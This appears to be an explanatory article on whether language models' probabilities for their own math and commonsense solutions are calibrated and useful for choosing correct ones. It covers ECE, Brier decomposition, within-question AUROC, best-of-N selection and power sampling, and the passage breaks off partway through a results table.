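# Calibration of language model probabilities on their own solutions, and the trained verifiers used to choose correct ones

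## How a generated solution gets a probability, and what calibration means

Large language models answer mathematics problems and questions about everyday life by writing a solution, a text that contains reasoning and ends in a final answer. A model can write many different solutions to one problem, and it assigns each a probability. If that probability indicated which solutions were correct, someone with ten attempts at a problem and no answer key could use it to pick one. Whether it does is a question of calibration, the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the forecast events happen. Research on this question developed in 2021 and 2022, when models could write step-by-step solutions but still got most hard problems wrong. The main remedy from that work was a second model, trained to judge solutions.

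### Writing a solution token by token

A language model is a neural network that continues a text. It works in tokens, short strings such as words, parts of words, digits and punctuation marks. From the text so far, the network computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those logits $z_j$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_j = \frac{\exp(z_j/T)}{\sum_l \exp(z_l/T)}$$

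The constant $T$ is the temperature, which the user sets. At $T=1$ the formula returns the model's own next-token probabilities, and a lower temperature shifts probability toward the most likely tokens. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 at $T=1$. At $T=0.7$ they become 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05, and as $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1.

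To produce text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. This is called sampling, and two runs on the same problem can produce quite different solutions. Greedy decoding instead picks the most probable token at every position, which is equivalent to a temperature of zero. It does not guarantee the most probable text overall. For example, if token A has probability 0.6 and its best continuation has 0.5, while token B has 0.4 and its best continuation has 0.9, greedy decoding picks A and produces a text with probability 0.30, even though the text starting with B has probability 0.36.

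Researchers match the temperature to the number of solutions they sample. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, used a temperature of 0 when their model had one guess at a problem and 0.7 when it had a hundred, values they found by trial. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 solutions per problem. With PaLM-540B, a Google model, they also used a temperature of 0.7 and sampled each token from the 40 most likely (top-k sampling).

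The solutions in these experiments are step-by-step texts. Wang and colleagues put a few worked examples before each problem. The model imitated them, writing out its reasoning and then "The answer is" followed by the final answer, which a program could extract. Writing the steps helped a good deal on grade-school problems. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to give the final answer directly, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. On competition problems, however, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) found in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* that the models of that year did slightly worse when they wrote their own steps first.

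By the chain rule of probability, the chance that sampling yields one particular solution $s$ to a problem $x$ is the product of the chances of its $K$ tokens, each conditional on the problem and on the tokens before it:

$$P(s \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(t_k \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{k-1})$$

This is the solution probability. It is minute for any text of ordinary length. A solution of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a solution probability of about 0.000027; at 200 tokens the figure drops below one in a billion, although the model was no less sure of each token. To take out the effect of length, researchers use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, the length-normalised probability:

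$$\left[\prod_{k=1}^{K} p(t_k \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{k-1})\right]^{1/K} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p(t_k \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{k-1})\right)$$

Wang and colleagues write the length-normalized probability as the exponential of the mean token log-probability. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) writes it as the nth root of the product of the n token probabilities. The two forms are equal, so a solution whose tokens each have probability 0.9 scores 0.9 under both, whatever its length.

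The product of the token probabilities and their geometric mean can rank solutions in opposite orders. A 50-token solution with a geometric mean of 0.85 has a product about eight times that of a 200-token solution with a geometric mean of 0.95, even though the longer solution ranks higher by geometric mean. Adding highly predictable filler lowers the product, as any extra token does, but raises the geometric mean.

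### Sampling candidates, scoring them, returning one

Nearly all methods in this field are variations on one procedure, called best-of-N. A model, the generator, samples $N$ solutions to a problem, called candidates. A scorer gives each candidate a number, and the program returns the one with the highest score. Cobbe and colleagues did this with 100 candidates per problem and a trained verifier as the scorer. Sample-and-rank is the version that takes the least computation, because it reuses the generator's own probability as the score. Majority voting counts final answers instead and needs no scores.

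A useful scorer does better than a random pick, which is right as often as the average candidate. It cannot do better than coverage, the share of problems for which at least one candidate is correct, because it can only choose among solutions the generator wrote. If a model solves a certain problem on 5% of its attempts, a random pick from 100 candidates is right 5% of the time, while a perfect scorer would be right 99.4% of the time, since the chance that at least one candidate is correct is $1 - 0.95^{100}$.

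Whether a candidate counts as correct depends, in most of these experiments, on the final answer alone. The benchmarks make that check easy:

- GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues released, tests basic arithmetic in 8,500 grade-school word problems of two to eight steps.
- MATH, from Hendrycks and colleagues, tests problem solving with 12,500 high-school competition problems in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty, and a program compares the final answer with the reference by exact match.
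- CommonsenseQA, from Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), in *CommonsenseQA*, tests everyday background knowledge in 12,247 questions with five options each, such as where on a river one could hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day (at a waterfall).
- StrategyQA, from *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (2021), tests yes-or-no questions that leave the reasoning steps unstated; the question in the title calls for a comparison of dates.

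Checking only the final answer accepts some bad solutions because, as Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge, flawed reasoning sometimes reaches the right number. The risk is greater when there are fewer possible answers. A blind guess is right one time in five on CommonsenseQA and, if yes and no are equally common, one time in two on StrategyQA. A correct final answer is therefore weaker evidence of sound reasoning on StrategyQA than on MATH.

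### Why a solution probability is not a forecast

A solution probability is the chance of writing that exact text. Correctness is a different event, and nothing in the chain-rule product refers to it. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, illustrate the difference with the capital of France. A model may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and the probability it gives to any one of these strings is not its confidence in the answer. A confidence in the answer would need the sum over every string that means Paris:

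$$P(\text{answer } a \mid x) = \sum_{s \,:\, \text{answer}(s) = a} P(s \mid x)$$

A worked solution can be worded in far more ways than a short answer such as the name of a city. Suppose a model always solves a certain problem correctly, using one of a thousand equally likely wordings. Each solution then has probability 0.001. That is the chance that the model will write that exact solution, but it is a very poor estimate of the chance that the solution is correct, which is 1. The two differ because the probabilities of all the texts a model could write for one problem sum to one, whereas any number of different solutions can be correct.

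Length normalisation produces numbers that look more like confidence, such as 0.9, but they are averages of next-token probabilities and do not measure how likely the solution is to be correct. Brom and Weigang (2026) point out in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that neither pre-training on next-token likelihood nor later tuning on human preferences requires the probability of an answer to match how often it is right. To forecast correctness from a solution's probability, someone has to collect solutions already known to be right or wrong and fit a function from that probability to the success rate.

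### Calibration and how researchers measure it

The standard treatment for neural networks is Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Their subject was classifiers, networks that assign an input to one of several classes and attach a confidence to the choice. Such a classifier has perfect calibration if, for every value $p$,

$$\Pr(\text{prediction correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

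When scores are calibrated, we expect 80 of every 100 candidate solutions with score 0.8 to be correct. Calibration is a property of groups of solutions and places no condition on any single solution, which is either right or wrong.

With finite data, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy in it. A plot of accuracy against confidence is a reliability diagram, on which perfect calibration is the diagonal. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the plot into a single number, the average gap weighted by the number of predictions $|B_m|$ in each of $M$ bins:

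$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m) \right|$$

Guo and colleagues used it to compare an old image classifier with a much deeper one on the same images. The old network's confidence roughly matched its accuracy. The deeper network was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy.

ECE has known defects. It changes with the choice of bins, and it comes out too high when bins contain few items. It is also not a proper score, which is a score whose expected value is best when forecasters report their true beliefs. A forecaster who always reports the overall success rate has an ECE of zero, even if they could have distinguished likely successes from likely failures.

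The Brier score is proper. For forecasts $p_i$ and outcomes $y_i$, where 1 stands for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, it is the mean squared error, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

It mixes two qualities that are worth pulling apart, and the algebra is short; *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets it out. Group the solutions by score, so that group $k$ holds a share $w_k$ of them, all with score $p_k$, of which a fraction $q_k$ is correct. The mean squared error inside the group is

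$$q_k(1-p_k)^2 + (1-q_k)p_k^2 = (p_k - q_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k)$$

Averaging over groups, and writing $\bar{y}$ for the overall fraction correct, gives

$$\text{Brier} = \text{uncertainty} + \text{reliability} - \text{resolution}$$

Here uncertainty is $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$, where $\bar{y}$ is the overall success rate. Reliability is the average of $(q_k - p_k)^2$, the squared gap between a group's success rate and its score. Resolution is the average of $(\bar{y} - q_k)^2$, the squared gap between the overall success rate and the group's. Both averages weight each group by its share $w_k$.

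The reliability term measures miscalibration, so its best value is zero. Resolution is large when the groups differ in how often their members are correct. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, notes that a forecaster who always issues the same probability has a resolution of zero. Uncertainty depends only on the problems and the generator, so no scorer can change it. This decomposition dates from 1973 work on weather forecasts. Some statisticians use plainer names for the terms, such as miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020).

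Discrimination is how well a score ranks correct items above incorrect ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots true-positive rate against false-positive rate as the acceptance threshold varies. Equivalently, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. Doubling every score or taking its logarithm doesn't change AUROC, because only the order of the scores matters. Unlike resolution, AUROC depends on the direction of the ranking, so a scorer that puts every wrong solution above every correct one has an AUROC of 0 but the same resolution as a perfect scorer.

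### A calibrated score that cannot choose

For example, a problem might have ten candidate solutions, four of them correct. One scorer gives all ten a score of 0.4. Another gives the correct ones 0.02 and the wrong ones 0.01.

| Measure | Constant scorer (all 0.4) | Small-number scorer (0.02 or 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, one bin per score value | 0 | 0.398 |
| Brier score | 0.240 | 0.384 |
| Reliability term (0 is best) | 0 | 0.384 |
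| Resolution term | 0 | 0.240 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Chance that the returned candidate is correct | 40% | 100% |

The constant scorer is perfectly calibrated but selects candidates no better than chance. The small-number scorer gives correct candidates probabilities fifty times too low, yet it always selects a correct one. Even the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, is better for the constant scorer, although the small-number scorer is better at selection. The choice of bins can also hide the difference in their ability to select correct candidates. With ten equal-width bins, 0.01 and 0.02 fall into the same bin, so ECE changes to 0.386 and the estimated resolution falls to zero.

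Bad calibration is also the easier fault to fix. Guo and colleagues review several methods that fit a map from score to probability on held-out examples with known outcomes. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Here it would map 0.01 to 0 and 0.02 to 1, giving a Brier score of zero. Temperature scaling divides a classifier's logits by one fitted constant, the same $T$ as in sampling but used for a different purpose. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this leaves classification accuracy unchanged. No such map can help the constant scorer separate correct solutions from wrong ones, because it would give every solution the same probability.

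However, the same map has to work for every problem. Suppose that on another, longer problem the correct candidates score 0.0002 and the wrong ones 0.0001. An increasing function cannot give 0.0002 a high probability of success and 0.01, the wrong candidates' score on the first problem, a low one. So no such map can calibrate the scores across both problems, even though picking the highest-scoring candidate still gives a correct solution on each.

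Poor calibration therefore doesn't imply that a model is bad at choosing correct solutions. Wang and colleagues came close to making this inference in a footnote. They found that the length-normalised probabilities of a model's solutions were close together, and inferred that the model was not well calibrated and so could not distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones. Closeness alone establishes neither point. The scores of 0.01 and 0.02 are close together, yet they separate correct solutions from wrong ones without error.

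### Discrimination between problems and within one

AUROC can also mislead if it is computed on candidates pooled from different problems. Suppose an easy problem has ten candidates, all scored 0.8, of which eight are correct, and a hard problem has ten candidates, all scored 0.2, of which two are correct. The score is perfectly calibrated. Pooling the candidates gives ten correct and ten incorrect ones, which form 100 correct-incorrect pairs. The correct candidate has the higher score in the 64 pairs that match a correct easy solution with an incorrect hard one, and the lower score in the 4 pairs that match a correct hard solution with an incorrect easy one. The other 32 pairs are ties, which count as half, so the pooled AUROC is $(64 + 16)/100 = 0.80$. That suggests the score is useful, but within each problem every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5 and choosing a solution by its score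 is no better than chance.

Taubenfeld and colleagues use the same construction with success rates of 95% and 5%, and *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses 90% and 10%. If two problems have equally many candidate solutions and success rates of $p$ and $1-p$, a score that depends only on the problem and is higher for the easier one has a pooled AUROC of exactly $p$. Pooled AUROC can therefore be arbitrarily close to 1 even when the score can't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions to the same problem.

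Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general formula. If $\lambda$ is the fraction of correct–incorrect pairs in which both solutions belong to the same problem, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

In the example, $\lambda$ is 0.32 and the between-problem AUROC is 64/68, or 0.94, so the formula gives a pooled AUROC of 0.80. In larger benchmarks, $\lambda$ is far smaller. With fifty easy and fifty hard problems like those in the example, only 1,600 of 250,000 pairs share a problem, so the pooled AUROC almost entirely measures how well the score tracks difficulty. With one solution per problem, a common design, $\lambda$ is zero.

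The confusion occurs in real data. Bulut reconstructed a published type of probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal signals after the first few tokens and predicts whether the attempt will succeed. After four tokens, its AUROC was 0.849 pooled across problems but 0.496, about chance, within problems. A crude stand-in for problem difficulty, computed without looking at the attempt, reached 0.873 on 192,000 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Bulut tested probes, not solution probabilities, but the same arithmetic applies to any score.

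Pooling can also reverse the ranking of two scorers, an effect related to Simpson's paradox that *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns about. Suppose that, for the same two problems, a new scorer gives 4 to correct and 3 to wrong solutions of the hard problem, and 2 to correct and 1 to wrong solutions of the easy one. It always chooses correctly within each problem, but its pooled AUROC is 0.36, compared with 0.80 for the score that cannot choose between solutions to the same problem.

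Choosing a solution therefore requires within-question discrimination, which compares only candidates for the same problem. Zhou and colleagues compute an AUROC for each question and average the results, leaving out questions whose candidates are all correct or all wrong, since the choice makes no difference there. Taubenfeld and colleagues pool all pairs of one correct and one wrong solution to the same question and report the fraction in which the correct solution scores higher, so questions with an even mix of correct and wrong candidates count more. Their formula, as printed, gives no credit for ties, so a constant score would get 0 rather than 0.5.

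They then compared confidence measures on nine open-weight models and four reasoning benchmarks, including GSM8K and MATH. Asking the model to rate its own solution as 0 or 1 gave the lowest calibration error after temperature scaling, 0.005, but also the weakest within-question discrimination, 52.2%, which made it the worst measure for choosing among candidate solutions. The length-normalised probability had the highest calibration error, 0.090, and a discrimination of 59.0%. The probability the model assigned to the token "1" when asked for that rating had the best discrimination, 62.3%, with a calibration error of 0.030.

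Even within-question discrimination is an average over pairs, whereas best-of-N depends only on which candidate scores highest. In the earlier problem with four correct candidates and six wrong ones, a scorer might rank one wrong candidate first, the four correct ones next, and the other five wrong ones last. It would order 20 of 24 pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.83, but the program would return a wrong solution.

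## Whether more probable solutions are more often correct

Returning the most probable of several candidates makes sense only if more probable solutions to the same problem are more often correct. Wang and colleagues published early evidence on this in 2022, as a side result of their work on majority voting.

### Votes weighted by probability

Wang and colleagues counted plain votes and also votes weighted by each candidate's probability. If correct solutions were clearly more probable than wrong ones, weighted voting would be more accurate than plain voting. They tried weighting by the solution probability and by the length-normalised probability. In a further variant, they chose the answer whose candidates had the highest average probability. The table gives the accuracy of PaLM-540B in per cent. MultiArith and SVAMP are further sets of arithmetic word problems.

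| How the final answer is chosen | GSM8K | MultiArith | SVAMP | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, one solution | 56.5 | 94.7 | 79.0 | 79.0 |
| Plain majority vote | 74.4 | 99.3 | 86.6 | 80.7 |
| Vote weighted by length-normalised probability | 74.1 | 99.3 | 86.8 | 80.7 |
| Vote weighted by solution probability | 59.9 | 92.2 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| Highest average length-normalised probability | 22.1 | 59.7 | 40.5 | 52.1 |
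| Highest average solution probability | 56.3 | 90.5 | 73.0 | 74.8 |

Weighting each candidate's vote by its length-normalised probability changed almost nothing, because the candidates for a problem were "similarly likely" under the model and so had nearly equal weights. If every weight lies between 0.90 and 0.95, for example, an answer with 20 votes always beats one with 18.

The candidates have similar probabilities per token, but the probabilities of whole solutions can differ widely. Two 100-token solutions with length-normalised probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90 differ in solution probability by a factor of more than 200. When votes are weighted by solution probability, one candidate can outweigh the other 39 together, which makes the vote close to sample-and-rank. This is probably why the weighted vote scored 59.9% on GSM8K, only 3.4 points above a single greedy solution. On the other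 three benchmarks in the table, it did worse than greedy decoding.

In their footnote on these near-equal scores, Wang and colleagues called the model "not well calibrated" and said this explains why earlier researchers had trained re-rankers. Miscalibration alone would not justify a re-ranker, since a function fitted to the model's probabilities can correct it. A re-ranker would be justified if those probabilities were poor at separating correct from incorrect solutions to the same question, but near-equal scores do not prove that they are.

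The result of a weighted vote, which adds up the scores of candidates that share an answer, also doesn't show whether correct solutions score higher. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which four of five candidates share a wrong answer and each score 1, while the only correct candidate scores 2. The wrong answer wins by 4 to 2, even though the score ranks the correct candidate above all the others.

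The rows for average probability, which Wang and colleagues included only for completeness, provide better evidence. Averaging removes the advantage of an answer that many candidates reached, so the choice depends only on the probabilities. With length-normalised probability, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 22.1%, less than half that of greedy decoding. A wrong answer that only one candidate reached is chosen whenever that candidate scores even slightly above the average for the correct answer, which is more likely when a problem has many different wrong answers. Accuracy fell less on CommonsenseQA, which has only five options, from 79.0% to 52.1%. The scores were too weak to pick out correct answers, so the footnote was probably right about discrimination, but none of these figures measures calibration.

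### Sample-and-rank and beam search in 2022

Wang and colleagues also tested sample-and-rank on code-davinci-001, an OpenAI model in the GPT-3 family. They sampled as many solutions as for majority voting and took the final answer from the one with the highest log-probability. Accuracy rose as they sampled more solutions, but by much less than with voting.

Part of that rise may only have made up for losses from random sampling. A single sample at a moderate temperature tends to be worse than the greedy solution. UL2-20B, an open Google model, got 23.6% on the algebra benchmark AQuA with greedy decoding and 19.7% with one random sample. Choosing the most probable of many samples brings the result back towards the greedy solution.

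Beam search looks for probable texts more systematically by extending several partial texts in parallel, keeping the most probable ones after each token, and returning the most probable complete text. With one beam, it is the same as greedy decoding. On AQuA, the accuracy of UL2-20B fell from 23.6% with one beam to 19.3% with five and 16.1% with ten. On MultiArith, the same beam counts gave 10.7%, 12.0% and 11.3%. A wider search for probable text thus did not reliably improve accuracy. But AQuA questions have five options, so UL2-20B was hardly better than guessing even with one beam, and its results are weak evidence about models that can solve the problems.

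### Four levels of comparison

Accuracy after selection depends on both the score and the rule that uses it to select solutions. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) measured the relation between probability and correctness directly and found that it depends on which solutions one compares.

The experiments used 14 open-weight models: Qwen3 in four sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math and Olmo 3, each in a base version, which only continues text, and a post-trained version, which follows instructions. (One line of the paper gives 12, but its list has 14.) The six benchmarks were MATH500, 500 problems from MATH; GPQA, graduate-level science questions; three subjects from the exam collection MMLU; MedQA, medical exam questions; HumanEval, programming tasks; and IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions about the form of its response.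 Unlike CommonsenseQA, none of them tests everyday knowledge.

The study covered eight decoding methods. Four of them change one next-token choice at a time: low-temperature sampling, top-k sampling, top-p sampling (which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p) and ε-sampling (which drops every token below a fixed probability). The other four look for probable texts as a whole. They are beam search, sample-and-rank and two versions of power sampling, which aims to draw each solution with a chance proportional to its probability raised to a power $\alpha$:

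$$P_\alpha(s \mid x) = \frac{P(s \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid x)^\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 4$, a solution that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. Low-temperature sampling is similar, but it sharpens each next-token choice without accounting for what can follow. The sum in the formula covers every possible text, so no program can compute it, and practical methods only approximate the power distribution.

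Among a model's responses to different problems in the same benchmark, the more probable ones were usually correct more often. Zenn and Geiping sorted a model's responses by log-probability into ten groups of equal size, then correlated the groups' average log-probabilities with their accuracies. For the base version of Qwen3-8B, the correlation was close to 1 on MATH500, positive but smaller on GPQA, HumanEval, MedQA and MMLU, and negative on IFEval. Across all models, the correlation depended on the benchmark and the type of model, and hardly at all on the decoding method.

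Averaging over groups makes such correlations look stronger than they are for single responses. A rank correlation on the ungrouped responses showed the same pattern with less extreme values. Problems also differ in difficulty, so more probable responses can be correct more often just because models write more probable text on easy problems.

Changing a decoding method's settings almost always changed the probability of the responses, but higher probability went with lower accuracy about as often as with higher accuracy. Comparing different methods showed no consistent relation either. No method reliably beat plain low-temperature sampling, even with the best setting for each benchmark chosen in hindsight. Beam search often produced less probable and less accurate responses. The software that Zenn and Geiping used ranks beams by a length-normalised score, so their result is not a clean test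 of searching for the most probable solution.

For choosing among candidates, the comparison that matters is between responses to the same prompt. Zenn and Geiping sampled 32 responses per prompt at a temperature of 0.25 and computed Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$ between log-probability and correctness. If a fraction $q$ of the responses is correct, this correlation is tied to the within-question AUROC by approximately

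$$\rho \approx \sqrt{3q(1-q)}\,\,(2\,\text{AUROC} - 1)$$

so that a correlation of zero corresponds to an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance. The correlations were spread symmetrically around zero on five of the six benchmarks. Only on MATH500 was the average clearly positive. Prompts that a model answered correctly more often also tended to have more positive correlations, though with a wide spread.

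A symmetric spread of correlations can arise by chance, so it doesn't show that the relation between probability and correctness is positive on some prompts and negative on others. With 32 responses per prompt and no relation at all, the correlations would still have a standard deviation of about 0.18. The low temperature also makes the responses to each prompt resemble each other, so the test covers a narrow range of probabilities.

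The voting results agree with the weak correlations. On MATH500, GPQA and MMLU, probability-weighted votes often did worse than plain majority votes when the candidates came from low-temperature sampling. Voting over candidates from power sampling instead mostly helped on MATH500 and mostly hurt on GPQA and MMLU.

Length could have distorted these results, because Zenn and Geiping used the log of the full solution probability, which drops with every added token. They repeated most of the analysis with the average log probability per token. The rank correlations across problems hardly changed. Some comparisons between methods changed sign, in both directions, and again no consistent relation appeared. They did not repeat the test on responses to the same prompt. For that case, Taubenfeld and colleagues had earlier found that length-normalised probability ranked the correct solution higher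 in 59.0% of pairs. On a question with half its responses correct, this would be a rank correlation of only about 0.16.

Zenn and Geiping also found that the relation across problems was stronger where accuracy was higher. Over all benchmarks, methods and models, the correlation between accuracy and the strength of the relation was 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones. They inferred that a model trained on its own most probable solutions must already be fairly accurate, or it will reinforce its errors. However, the data points cluster by benchmark, so the trend may come from differences between benchmarks such as MATH500 and IFEval rather than from accuracy itself.

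These results cover models of up to about 8 billion parameters and responses of at most 3,072 tokens. The main results exclude Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model writes a long chain of reasoning before it responds. With that mode on, the models often reached the token limit before giving an answer.

### The case for seeking probable solutions

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, were more optimistic. They applied power sampling with $\alpha = 4$ to models with no further training for reasoning. Their program writes a solution in blocks. After each block, it repeatedly picks a random earlier point, rewrites the text from there, and accepts or rejects the new version mainly according to its probability. This used about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

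Power sampling raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 from 49.6% to 74.8%. The same model reached 78.5% after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model when its final answer passes an automatic check. Power sampling also raised accuracy on GPQA from 27.8% to 38.9%.

These gains bear directly on the relation between probability and correctness. Let $c(s)$ be 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. The expected accuracy on a problem under power sampling is then the average of $c(s)$ under $P_\alpha$, and differentiating it gives a formula that Zenn and Geiping state for any property of a solution:

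$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{P_\alpha}[c(s)] = \text{Cov}_{P_\alpha}\big(c(s),\ \log P(s \mid x)\big)$$

Raising $\alpha$ slightly therefore improves accuracy on a problem exactly when its correct solutions have a higher average log-probability than its wrong ones. If exact power sampling improves accuracy over a whole benchmark, log-probability and correctness must be positively related, on average, among solutions to the same problem for at least some values of $\alpha$ between 1 and the value used.

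A later paper with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), states this relation as a general tendency, based on findings that RLVR makes models concentrate on solutions that were already probable under the base model. But these findings show only that training for correct answers leads to probable solutions. Wrong solutions to the same problem could be just as probable, and ruling that out requires comparing correct and wrong solutions to the same prompt.

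Lowering the temperature produced most of the gain in Karan and Du's experiments. A temperature of 0.25 raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 from 49.6% to 69.0%, and power sampling added 5.8 points. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, further separated the effects of lower temperature and power sampling. They generated several solutions at a temperature of 0.25 and returned the one with the highest total log-probability (sample-and-rank) or the highest mean log-probability (equivalent to ranking by length-normalised probability). The table shows accuracy in per cent.

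| Model | Benchmark | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.25 | Highest total | Highest mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | MATH500 | 39.0 | 63.1 | 62.6 | 67.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, post-trained | MATH500 | 73.1 | 75.4 | 75.9 | 77.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, post-trained | MATH500 | 38.9 | 41.7 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | GPQA | 28.6 | 31.4 | 32.2 | 32.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, post-trained | GPQA | 35.9 | 35.1 | 36.5 | 36.5 |
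| Phi-3.5-mini, post-trained | GPQA | 29.1 | 29.4 | 28.6 | 28.7 |

On MATH500, ranking by the mean improved on low-temperature sampling by 1.6 to 4.1 points, while ranking by the total changed the score by −0.5 to 2.1 points. On GPQA the changes ranged from −0.8 to 1.4 points, where one point is about two of the 198 questions. MATH500 was also the exception in Zenn and Geiping's results.

Talwar and colleagues then selected more aggressively for probability. They generated 16 solutions in parallel and, after every 64 tokens, replaced them with copies of the four most probable so far. On MATH500, this method came within about a point of an advanced power-sampling method for all three models. On GPQA, it did worse than plain low-temperature sampling for all three, by 1.7 to 2.9 points. They concluded that power-sampling programs get their gains by keeping the most probable texts, and don't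 reach the power distribution with a realistic amount of computation.

That conclusion makes it harder to interpret Karan and Du's finding that accuracy on MATH500 changed little once $\alpha$ exceeded 2. By the covariance formula, a plateau would mean that probability no longer separated correct from wrong solutions among those still likely to be drawn. But if the program barely responds to $\alpha$, accuracy would plateau even if probability still separated them.

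Talwar and colleagues trained models to match the power distribution more closely. The post-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B improved to 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, its best results in their comparison. Phi-3.5-mini gained 1.9 points over low-temperature sampling on MATH500 and nothing on GPQA. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B ended up writing responses that were far too short, because short texts have high solution probabilities.

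Karan and Du note that maximising probability outright is not necessarily best for reasoning. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) support this with a theorem in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*. Perplexity is the reciprocal of length-normalised probability, so low perplexity means high probability. They proved that if a compact Transformer, the standard type of language model, predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence with very low perplexity that the model predicts wrongly. Low perplexity therefore does not guarantee correctness, but the theorem does not establish how often such sequences occur among sampled solutions.

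### Where low probability does signal errors

Lowering the temperature helps base models a great deal, but picking the most probable of the resulting solutions helps little. A possible explanation is that very improbable tokens often cause errors, and that probability is a much weaker guide to correctness among solutions with few such tokens. *Sample Smart, Not Hard* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence about the errors that improbable tokens cause.

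They fed reference solutions to models one token at a time. At each position they recorded the probability of the model's top token, which they call its confidence, and the rank the model gave the actual next token. When Qwen2.5-1.5B had a confidence above 0.8, its top token matched the reference 90.7% of the time and its second choice 3.9% of the time. At low confidence, even the top token seldom matched. Averaged over groups of tokens, the match rate rose with probability along a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes, so token probabilities were informative about which token came next in a correct solution.

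This is a strict notion of a correct token, because a different word can continue a solution equally well. Low confidence may mean that the model has no good continuation, or that it has several. To find out which, Li and colleagues had a model sample only at positions where its confidence fell within a certain range, choose the top token everywhere else, and then took a majority vote over the final answers. Sampling at the least confident positions did not improve accuracy and produced few new final answers. The largest gains came from sampling at confidences between 0.3 and 0.6. If the least confident positions had mostly been choices between equally good continuations, sampling there should have made the solutions more varied without making them worse.

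Complete solutions with more sampled tokens of probability below 0.1 were correct less often. That correlation could come from difficulty, since hard problems produce both uncertain tokens and wrong answers. Li and colleagues got cleaner evidence by changing the decoding on the same problems. They forced models to take the most probable token whenever that token's probability was below 0.3, and left sampling unchanged elsewhere. They tested this on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, with problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. The share of correct solutions rose from 48.7% to 55.2% on the 2024 problems and from 56.1% to 59.9% on the 2025 problems.

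The benefit shrank with majority voting over many solutions. With 32 solutions per problem, accuracy stayed at 92.6% on the 2024 problems and rose from 90.0% to 91.1% on the 2025 ones. Among small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, the rule improved the accuracy of a 32-solution majority vote by 2.0 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 2.4 points for the 1.5-billion one, but added nothing for the 3-billion one. Avoiding improbable tokens therefore makes single solutions more reliable, especially from weaker models, but this does not imply that the most probable of several finished solutions is the best one to return.

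### Larger reasoning models

Zhou and colleagues extended the comparison to models of up to 32 billion parameters that write long chains of reasoning, using AIME problems and GPQA. One of their scores averages the log-probability of the model's top token at each position in the response. It is close to length-normalised log-probability, differing only at positions where the model sampled a different token.

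The table gives two measures, and random scores would give 0.5 on both. The same-question figure is the within-question AUROC. The other is the probability that, of two questions, the one the model answers correctly more often also has the higher average score.

| Model | Same question | Different questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.493 | 0.640 |
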